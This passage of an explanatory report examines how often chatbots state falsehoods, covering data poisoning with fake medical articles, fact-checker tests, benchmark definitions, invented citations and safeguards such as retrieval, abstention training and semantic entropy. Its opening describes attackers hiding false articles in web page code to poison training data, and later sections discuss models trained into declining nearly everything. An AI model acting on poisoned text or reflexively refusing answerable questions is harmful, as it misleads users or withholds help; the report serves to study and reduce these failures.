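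That is one part in 100,000, but the false text's effect depends mainly on how much other text covers the same subject. Suppose accurate text about an operation makes up 0.01 percent of a training set and false text about it makes up another 0.001 percent. Then about 9 percent of the training text on that operation is false. If a disease is invented, all of the training text about it is false, however large the training set is.

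The standard medical benchmarks did not detect the damaged models, probably because such tests cover a wide range of medicine and the false articles concerned only certain topics. A model could learn falsehoods about those topics and still answer most test questions correctly, so a good overall score is weak evidence that a model is right about any one drug or operation.

The researchers also showed how an attacker could hide a false article in a web page's code, where human visitors wouldn't see it but a program collecting training text might. Their example was a fabricated study about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anesthesia. Developers filter their training text, so an article on the web won't necessarily be used to train a model. The experiment measured what happens once false text gets through the filters, and the bixonimania papers suggest that false text may be more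 likely to get through if it looks like research.

### Fakes in the news

News is difficult for chatbots because false claims often spread before anyone has published a correction. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, began testing this in February 2026. Before publishing each fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models. They asked it again after publication.

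In August 2026, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and some entries cover several models. The table counts the entries in which each model made a mistake.

| Model | Before the fact check | After the fact check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
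| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

These are not error rates, because Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions or correct answers. The list also includes only mistakes that Full Fact's reporters considered major.

Pictures and videos account for 27 of the 33 earlier entries. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted an AI-generated image of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. Four of the five models accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok also accepted a fake image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire, and identified the fire in a 2022 video from Saudi Arabia as the result of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

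Models also sometimes rejected genuine material as fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. A model that simply rejected more material would make more of these errors, just as warnings about false premises led models to reject true ones.

In the clearest case of a model following false pages, the reporters asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. It correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concern about Khan's policies. Its links led to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact regularly debunks.

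Chatbots often corrected their answers after a fact check was published. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair image did so, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for a victory celebration. Grok used Full Fact's article to correct its answer about the ambulances. But a published correction helps only if the software finds it and the model follows it. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to give the right answer about the image of Earth, while two other Gemini models still got it wrong.

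Grok also replaced one error with another. It first said, correctly, that Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the country, but it attributed a false quotation to Mamdani. After the fact check, it dropped the quotation but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

OpenAI and Google objected that the test didn't reflect ordinary use because Full Fact accessed the models through an API. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files. This is a serious limitation for the visual claims, since a model that can't see a picture may have little besides the post's caption to judge it by. The limitation matters less for a user who pastes in the same link.

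Google also described the Gemini models as out of date, and found that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. However, Full Fact had published its articles by then, so the retest shows that Gemini could give the right answer once a correction was available, but not what it would have answered on the day a fake began to spread.

### When does searching do more good than harm?

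Fetched pages can also correct a model's errors, especially about events after its training. NewsGuard's yearly comparison of ten chatbots shows both effects. According to The Decoder, when prompted about false claims, the chatbots repeated them 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent of the time in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero.

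Refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17. If every response either repeated the claim, debunked it or declined to answer, successful debunkings rose by 14 points, from 51 to 65 percent. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the changes to web access and a greater willingness to answer, and notes that both made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts. The figures don't show how much each contributed. NewsGuard also tests false claims that are already spreading, so its results are weak evidence of how searching affects answers to ordinary questions.

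The pages a chatbot fetches can correct its wrong answers or replace right ones with errors, so whether searching helps depends partly on how much the model already gets right. The same is true of raising the temperature.

Suppose reading web pages corrects 60 percent of a chatbot's wrong answers but makes 10 percent of its right answers wrong. On recent events, where the chatbot might be right only 10 percent of the time without searching, accuracy would rise to 63 percent. On well-established facts, where it might be right 95 percent of the time without searching, accuracy would fall to 88.5 percent. In practice, the drop on established facts would probably be smaller, because most pages about them are accurate.

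The balance therefore also depends on what has been published about the question. A search for the capital of Australia finds many accurate pages, so one bad page should do little damage. A search for bixonimania in April 2024 could find almost nothing except the hoax. Similarly, a search about a fake news photograph can find almost nothing except the false claim until somebody checks the photograph, and people are most likely to ask about it before then. During that time, the best answer is often that no reliable source has confirmed the claim, but by August 2025 the chatbots in NewsGuard's test had stopped declining to answer.

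## How often do current chatbots get facts wrong?

No single error rate describes current chatbots. Recent figures range from 0.8 percent of the claims in typical ChatGPT conversations to 90 percent of answers about elections. These figures can all be correct because the researchers asked different questions, gave the chatbots different tools and counted different things as errors.

### What a published rate depends on

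A chatbot's error rate depends heavily on the questions, since one that can name every capital city may get many tax law questions wrong. Tests also measure different skills. The blog CodingFleet compared a test of factual recall with one by the company Vectara that measures how faithfully models summarize documents. Claude Opus 4.7 hallucinated more often than GPT-5.5 on Vectara's test (12.0 percent against 9.3) but did better on the recall test.

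Web access also affects accuracy. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested how well models could judge whether claims were true. Using only their training, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 out of 1. Reasoning raised scores by just 0.06 on average, and web search helped more, but unevenly.

How much a search helps may depend on the user's language. Stanford HAI, a research institute, tested six chatbots on recent news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and the chatbots did worse on news in Hindi.

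Rates also depend on what counts as a fault. Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

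For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists in 18 countries assessed news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Only 20 percent of all the answers had a problem with factual accuracy, and the other flawed answers had faults such as poor sourcing or missing context.

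### More right answers and more wrong ones

The last complication is that models sometimes decline to answer. Suppose two models receive the same 1,000 questions. Model A nearly always answers, while Model B declines when it is unsure.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 700 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 280 | 100 |
| Questions declined | 20 | 300 |
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 70% | 60% |
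| Wrong answers out of all questions | 28% | 10% |
| Wrong answers out of answers given | 29% | 14% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 93% | 25% |
| Net score (right minus wrong, per 100 questions) | 42 | 50 |

Model A is more accurate, yet it gives almost three times as many false answers. Its error rate can be 28, 29 or 93 percent, depending on how it is calculated.

The 93 percent figure is a "hallucination rate" as defined in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, but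 people often misread it as the share of all answers that are false.

Real models can differ in the same way as the imaginary pair. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, 57 percent, but its net score was only 20, so it must have answered about 37 percent of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net score of 33 and an accuracy of at most 56 percent, so it must have answered at most about 23 percent incorrectly.

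### Where the newest models stand

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads the current version of the benchmark with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12 percent, which is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right.

Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. The rate here covers only the questions a model fails to get right, so each version was wrong on at most 4 percent of all questions. Both also answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2 did at its highest-scoring setting. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, at different settings, and a model with Gemini's hallucination rate and a net score of 64 or less can't have an accuracy much above 66 percent.

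Which of the two is better depends on how much a wrong answer costs. The net score subtracts one point for each. With a penalty of three points, as in the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.75, Fable's score would fall from 67 to about 43. Gemini would beat that if it got more than about half the questions right. (No OpenAI model is in the top three on accuracy, net score or hallucination rate, so the leading results don't show where GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest, stands.)

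A low hallucination rate alone is not a reason to trust a model. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights. Such a small model can't store many facts, so it presumably declined to answer nearly all the questions.

The best scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong. Just four of 40 models had positive scores, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

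| Date | Model with the highest net score | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| After October 2026, with harder questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 |

The last row understates the progress. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 24 percent of the older set wrong in September, and its successor got half that share wrong on the harder set.

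There is little sign that developers have raised their scores by training on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published. Across 86 models, net scores on the public questions were on average within 0.2 points of those on the questions it keeps private.

The makers' own figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.2 percent. The benchmark seems to measure false claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, not its factual knowledge. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do on a "capability-hallucination evaluation," which matches the ratio of the two figures.

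The numbers also changed after publication. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Astra's rate went from 4.2 to 2 percent within hours of the launch and later back to 4.2. Sol's went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model and the setup. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, objected that the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions.

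Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, on factual questions in several languages. According to a summary by hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, it got 12.1 percent wrong and answered "unsure" on 55.2 percent. If the rest were right, it answered about 33 percent of the questions correctly, and about 27 percent of its answers other than "unsure" were wrong. The model still had the lowest share of wrong answers among those Anthropic compared.

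### The same questions every day

Most benchmarks test each model over a short period, but people use chatbots all year, and their answers can change. Full Fact set out to measure this after its trial with fact checks earlier in 2026. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some questions were simple, and others concerned disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. People, not software, marked the answers, using five criteria:

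- factuality, which includes avoiding hallucination and representing the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness, or whether the information is up to date
- consistency over time and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on matters of democratic importance

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all of it, so a user in Scotland could get an answer that is true only in England.

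In a few cases a chatbot clearly gave inconsistent answers, and one model stopped answering coherently. The random draw of tokens, a search that finds different pages, or an update to the model could cause such changes.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day makes occasional errors much easier to find. If a chatbot gets a particular question wrong on one day in ten, at random, a researcher who asks once has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, while one who asks every day for ten weeks is almost certain to find it. But the approximately 1,540 answers each chatbot gives over ten weeks cover only 22 questions, too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general.

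The Open Data Institute, or ODI, which tested models on questions about British public services, also found high levels of inconsistency.

### Why 57 percent of financial answers failed

In September 2026, news reports said that chatbots get financial questions wrong 57 percent of the time. The figure comes from Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers and so has an interest in showing that consumers shouldn't rely on general chatbots. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, on subjects including mortgages, pensions, student loans and inheritance tax. The models included free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

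On average, the 17 models still in service passed 43 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning did best, at 61 percent. Paid models failed 49 percent of the time and free ones 63 percent. Among the free models, ChatGPT-5.6 Luna failed 56 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82 percent. (Paying more may not help on every subject. On the ODI's questions about public services, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, smaller models often did about as well as large commercial ones.)

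To pass, an answer had to include every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. This standard produces high failure rates even when most of an answer is right. For example, a model with a 90 percent chance of getting each item right would pass about 43 percent of the time if answers needed eight items, and about 12 percent of the time if they needed 20. The item counts are invented, but the results happen to match Saturn's pass rates for all questions and for hard questions, respectively. The hard questions involved several interacting tax rules. Even on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, the pass rate was only 54 percent.

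Most of the failures that Randall lists by type were omissions. In 18.4 percent of failures, the answer left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and in another 37.1 percent it was incomplete in some other way. Invented rules made up 6.1 percent of failures and outdated guidance 2.3 percent. If each failed answer counts under one type, then out of every 100 answers:

- 43 passed
- about 32 failed because something was missing
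- three or four contained an invented rule
- about one relied on outdated guidance
- about 21 failed in other ways, which could include wrong calculations

These figures don't give an exact rate of falsehoods, because an incomplete answer may also contain a false statement. But the share of answers that state something false is probably well below 57 percent. Saturn's strict marking makes sense as a test of financial guidance, because leaving out a tax deadline can cost someone as much as misstating it, but it is a poor measure of hallucination.

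### The medical study

In another widely reported study, published in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, seven researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance (TagTeam, *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*). Two experts independently rated all 250 answers and judged 30 percent somewhat problematic and 20 percent highly problematic (BMJ Future Health, 2026).

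"Problematic" is a broader category than "wrong", since an answer can mislead by omitting a warning or giving weak evidence too much weight. The 20 percent rated highly problematic is a better guide to serious faults than the "half" in the headline, but neither figure counts false statements.

Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. They leave more room for error than closed questions because the chatbot has to choose what to include. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. This may be because there is a lot of careful public information about vaccines and cancer, while much of what people write about diets and stem cell treatments is advertising.

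Overall, the five chatbots did not differ significantly in quality, although Gemini gave the fewest highly problematic answers and Grok gave more than expected. (The published summary gives Grok's figure as 29 of 50. This probably includes the somewhat problematic answers, because otherwise Grok alone would account for more than half of all the highly problematic ones.)

The chatbots answered confidently and with few caveats. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports only two refusals to answer, both from Meta AI. Journals take months to review and publish a study, so the models tested were probably older than those available when the results came out.

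### Invented references

Researchers can measure invented references more precisely than bad medical advice, because an article either exists or doesn't. For *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of four chatbots for literature reviews on aflatoxins (poisons made by molds), hospital cleaning and vaccination against human papillomavirus, each citing ten articles. They made each request three times, in Italian and without logging in, on March 24 and 25, 2026, for a total of 360 references.

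Only 128 of the 360, or 36 percent, were articles with every detail correct. The chatbots returned no reference in 87 cases, mostly because Meta AI failed to complete the task, and in 83 cases they gave something other than a journal article, such as a guideline, a blog or a video. These cases, which did not involve invented articles, account for much of the shortfall. Of the 190 articles the chatbots cited, 67 percent were correct in every detail.

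The paper also reports how many of the cited articles the researchers could trace, which makes it possible to separate inventions from smaller mistakes.

| Chatbot | Articles cited | Correct in every detail | Real, with at least one error | Could not be traced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | 82 | 71 | 11 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 71 | 46 | 15 | 10 |
| Perplexity | 27 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Meta AI | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
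| Total | 190 | 128 | 40 | 22 |

About 12 percent of the cited articles were complete fabrications. ChatGPT's fabrications were probably almost all in one list. Its first two lists of articles on vaccination had 12 fully correct references in total, but the third had only one. The researchers gave five penalty points for each article that didn't exist, and the third list received 45 points, so nine of its ten references may have been made up. A user who asked only once could have received either a mostly correct list or an almost entirely false one, and couldn't have told which from the wording.

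Searching the web probably helped Grok, because one of its lists contained only articles published in 2026, which a model trained earlier could not have memorized. But Perplexity also searches the web and did badly, so web access doesn't guarantee sound references.

These results describe old models. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, Grok a version of Grok-2 and Meta AI a version of Llama 3, all from 2024. The researchers chose them because anyone could use them for free and without an account, so they may represent what casual users received in early 2026. The results don't show how often Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra would invent a reference.

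An earlier experiment, described by Mallett (2025) in *Study*, found more fabrication. Researchers at Deakin University in Australia had ChatGPT write six literature reviews on depression, binge eating and body dysmorphic disorder. Of the reviews' 176 references, 35 (20 percent) did not exist, 64 were real but contained errors, such as a wrong date or page number, and 77 were correct. Mallett's headline counts the real references with errors as fabricated too, which raises the rate from 20 to 56 percent.

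ChatGPT gave a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a published article, for more than 94 percent of the invented references. In 64 percent of those cases, the code led to a real article on an unrelated subject, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have accepted a false reference.

### What has improved since 2023

Progress since 2023 is hard to measure on a single scale because researchers replace tests that become too easy, and few tests have stayed the same. The clearest gains are in factual recall and in declining to answer. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist, asked 29 models about his own life and found that several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing (Monperrus, 2026). They did better than the three chatbots that were asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, but a test on one person's biography can't show how the same models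 would do with other people.

Chatbots show less sign of progress on false claims in the news. NewsGuard found that the rate at which they repeated such claims rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. The rise is smaller without refusals, because the chatbots repeated the false claim in about 26 percent of the answers they gave in 2024. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude, at just over 28 percent.

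If the chatbots were still answering everything in 2026, the rate per answer rose from 26 to 35 percent and then fell to 28 percent, with no clear trend. Each round used different false claims, and the January round used only ten.

Chatbots also still state most errors as fluently as facts. Saturn found that they gave wrong financial answers in the same authoritative tone as correct ones, and the medical researchers observed much the same.

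### Hard tests and ordinary questions

Benchmark designers choose hard questions because a test that every model passes can't show which is best. Error rates on these tests are therefore much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this warning about its safety tests, which OpenAI built around cases that earlier models had handled badly. The same applies to tests of factual knowledge. Most models' scores fell when Artificial Analysis dropped the easy questions from its benchmark, although the models had not changed.

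GPT-5.1 gives a rough idea of the size of the gap. In November 2025, it was one of the models that were right only slightly more often than wrong on the Artificial Analysis benchmark. OpenAI also tested it on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and AIgazine summarizes the results:

| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Answers with at least one major error |
| --- | --- | --- |
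| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The figures in the second column are higher because a typical answer makes several claims. If each claim has a 0.8 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with eight claims has about a 6 percent chance of containing at least one error.

These are the best available figures for everyday error, but OpenAI was testing its own models. It graded them with another AI model that had web access, and that grader could miss an error that also appears on the web. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and newer models may do better, though not necessarily, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5.

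A chatbot with a low average error rate can still be wrong often on some kinds of questions. Suppose 90 percent of the questions people ask are easy and a chatbot gets 1 percent of them wrong, while the other 10 percent are hard and it gets 30 percent of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 3.9 percent, but more than three-quarters of its errors come from the hard questions. The error rate in everyday use is a fair guide for someone who mostly asks about family and cooking, but the harder tests are a better guide for someone asking about an unusual tax problem or an obscure reference.

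## Which safeguards reduce false answers?

Developers can give a model sources to work from, train it to decline when it is likely to be wrong, compare several answers to the same question, or have another system check each claim. All four methods reduce false answers, but each misses errors that another can catch.

### Searching and citing sources

When a chatbot uses retrieval, developers usually tell the model to cite a source for each claim so that readers can check it.

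For short questions with an answer on the web, retrieval works very well. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got only 24 percent right from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search got 95.1 percent right. About 3 percent of the test's own answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room for a higher score.

Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model adds two follow-up questions to each conversation. The tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic checker counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, it counted any response that used a nonexistent package or function.

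| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

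Searching halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but each model did slightly worse with search in one subject. These rates are higher than the share of false statements, because a true claim also counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it.

Searching got rid of most invented references. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Claude and from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2. Unsupported content remained more common. It fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent of Claude's claims, but only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent of GPT-5.2's. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they often couldn't check the details. Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, which probably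 explains much of the difference between them.

One model claimed that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the paper that introduced the benchmark. The paper is real, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

In long conversations, a false reference becomes part of the input for later answers. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in the models' first answers reappeared later in the conversation.

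Unsupported citations are also common in the long reports that "deep research" tools write. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. They used software to check whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
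| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching made the citations less accurate. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools at most twice, the cited pages supported 79 percent of its claims, compared with 17 percent when the limit was 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80 to 58 percent. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they combine too many pages.

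The scoring may explain part of this drop. The software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including any that the model had taken from another source. A report based on more searches may well contain more such sentences. The software also counted a claim as unsupported if the AI judge was uncertain.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another test, in which the sources supported 78 percent of the claims made by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent of those made by Claude with search. But in the paper's own tests, commercial systems fabricated between 3 and 13 percent of the web addresses they cited. A working link is therefore a fairly weak sign that a claim is true, and even a page that supports the claim may be wrong.

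### Training a model to decline

Developers can also change what they reward during reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, training favors guessing over abstaining, as ordinary benchmarks do. *KARL* (2026) found that this kind of reward made models more accurate but stopped them from abstaining at all.

The usual alternative gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This applies the threshold scoring rule, with a threshold of 0.5, during training instead of testing. According to *TIAR* (2026), Wei and colleagues used three-way rewards in 2025 to reduce hallucination by 19.1 percent.

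The model may learn to decline too often. In one common training method, the model writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a wrong answer scores −1 and declining scores 0. If a model tries a hard question eight times, gives six wrong answers and says "I don't know" twice, the average score is −0.75, so declining becomes more likely. Lowering the score for declining to −0.9 would make no difference here, because the algorithm usually divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of the scores, which shrinks by the same proportion.

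Once all eight attempts are "I don't know", they score the same, and the model learns nothing more from that question. It might have produced the right answer on the twentieth attempt, but it now outputs only "I don't know". *KARL* describes how this can happen across many questions early in training, after which the model doesn't recover.

One remedy is to penalize the model for declining a question that has an answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) compared penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 point. With no penalty, the model was best at declining unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply. Adding a penalty restored much of that accuracy, but the model then correctly declined fewer unanswerable questions.

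Another remedy is to vary the reward for declining to answer by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that search the web. The reward is roughly 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. Declining earns about 0.1 points on a question the model would get right 90 percent of the time, and about 0.9 points on one it would get right 10 percent of the time. The algorithm also lowers the reward when the model has been declining more than expected and raises it when the model has been declining less.

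*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that training models with a moderate reward for declining to answer could greatly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

A model that declines uncertain questions can hardly avoid declining some that it would have answered correctly. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini avoided almost ten wrong answers for every right one it lost by abstaining, a trade most users would probably accept. OLMo 3, which declined nearly everything in Moon's experiment, avoided only about two wrong answers for every right one it lost.

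Chatbots are least reliable at declining to answer when the question is about something real but obscure. Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions about invented artworks and papers and about real but little-known ones. The models were more likely to decline when the subject was invented. The researchers suggest that the training text contains enough about an obscure paper to prompt an answer, but not enough to make it correct.

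### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing will often give different answers to the same question, while one that has learned the answer will usually repeat it. In 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* turned this into a test that needs no outside source. A program asks the question ten times at a temperature above zero and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, as "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. The program then measures how scattered the answers are:

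H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answers in group *i*, ln is the natural logarithm, and H is the semantic entropy.

Suppose a model is asked ten times when Adam Kalai finished his dissertation. Five answers give 2001, three give 2002 and two give 1999.

| Year | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| 2002 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 1999 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
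| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.030 |

The entropy is about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, about 0.33 if nine agreed and one differed, and about 2.30 if all ten were different. A developer chooses a cutoff, such as 0.6, and the program withholds or flags any answer above it. With that cutoff, the program would flag this answer even though the most common year, 2001, is correct. Entropy measures how much the model's answers vary, which is only indirect evidence of whether an answer is true.

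The program has to group answers by meaning. If it compared exact wording, ten differently phrased sentences that all gave 2001 would score 2.30, the same as ten different years. But the grouping can go wrong. In one example from the 2024 paper, some answers gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The program put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the groups can also depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. Their alternative lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

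Longer texts take extra steps to check. For biographies written by GPT-4, the 2024 researchers used software to split each biography into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software compared those answers with the original claim.

The researchers measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are all old now.

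Semantic entropy does much worse in a newer study. In September 2026, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested it with four models on seven sets of questions and documents (*From Tokens to Semantics*, 2026). For GPT-5.4, the newest model, the standard version scored between 0.48 and 0.62, little better than chance.

The main reason is that the model's false answers often agreed with each other. Depending on the test, all the samples fell into a single group for 39 to 99 percent of the questions that led to a hallucination. The 99 percent figure probably exaggerates how often a model repeated the same error. It comes from summaries of financial texts, and the researchers grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity, not by whether each implied the other, so two summaries that differ in one number can easily count as the same.

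Pawar and colleagues got better results by also using token probabilities. A model can choose the same wrong year ten times while giving another year a fairly high probability each time. However, between 21 and 56 percent of the hallucinations in a single group, depending on the test, had lower token uncertainty than a typical correct answer. For GPT-5.4, the best method varied by test and scored between 0.67 and 0.81. A detector that combined both kinds of evidence was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it needs examples that people have already marked as right or wrong.

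Asking repeatedly also takes more computation, which Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Decoding Memories* at 5 to 10 times that of a single answer. They made the process up to three times faster by reusing computation when several answers begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is".

### Why repeated errors escape

If all ten answers say that Kalai finished his dissertation in 2002, there is only one group and its share is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten had correctly said 2001. Sebastian Farquhar, who led the 2024 work, acknowledged this when the work was published, saying, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," according to the University of Oxford (2024).

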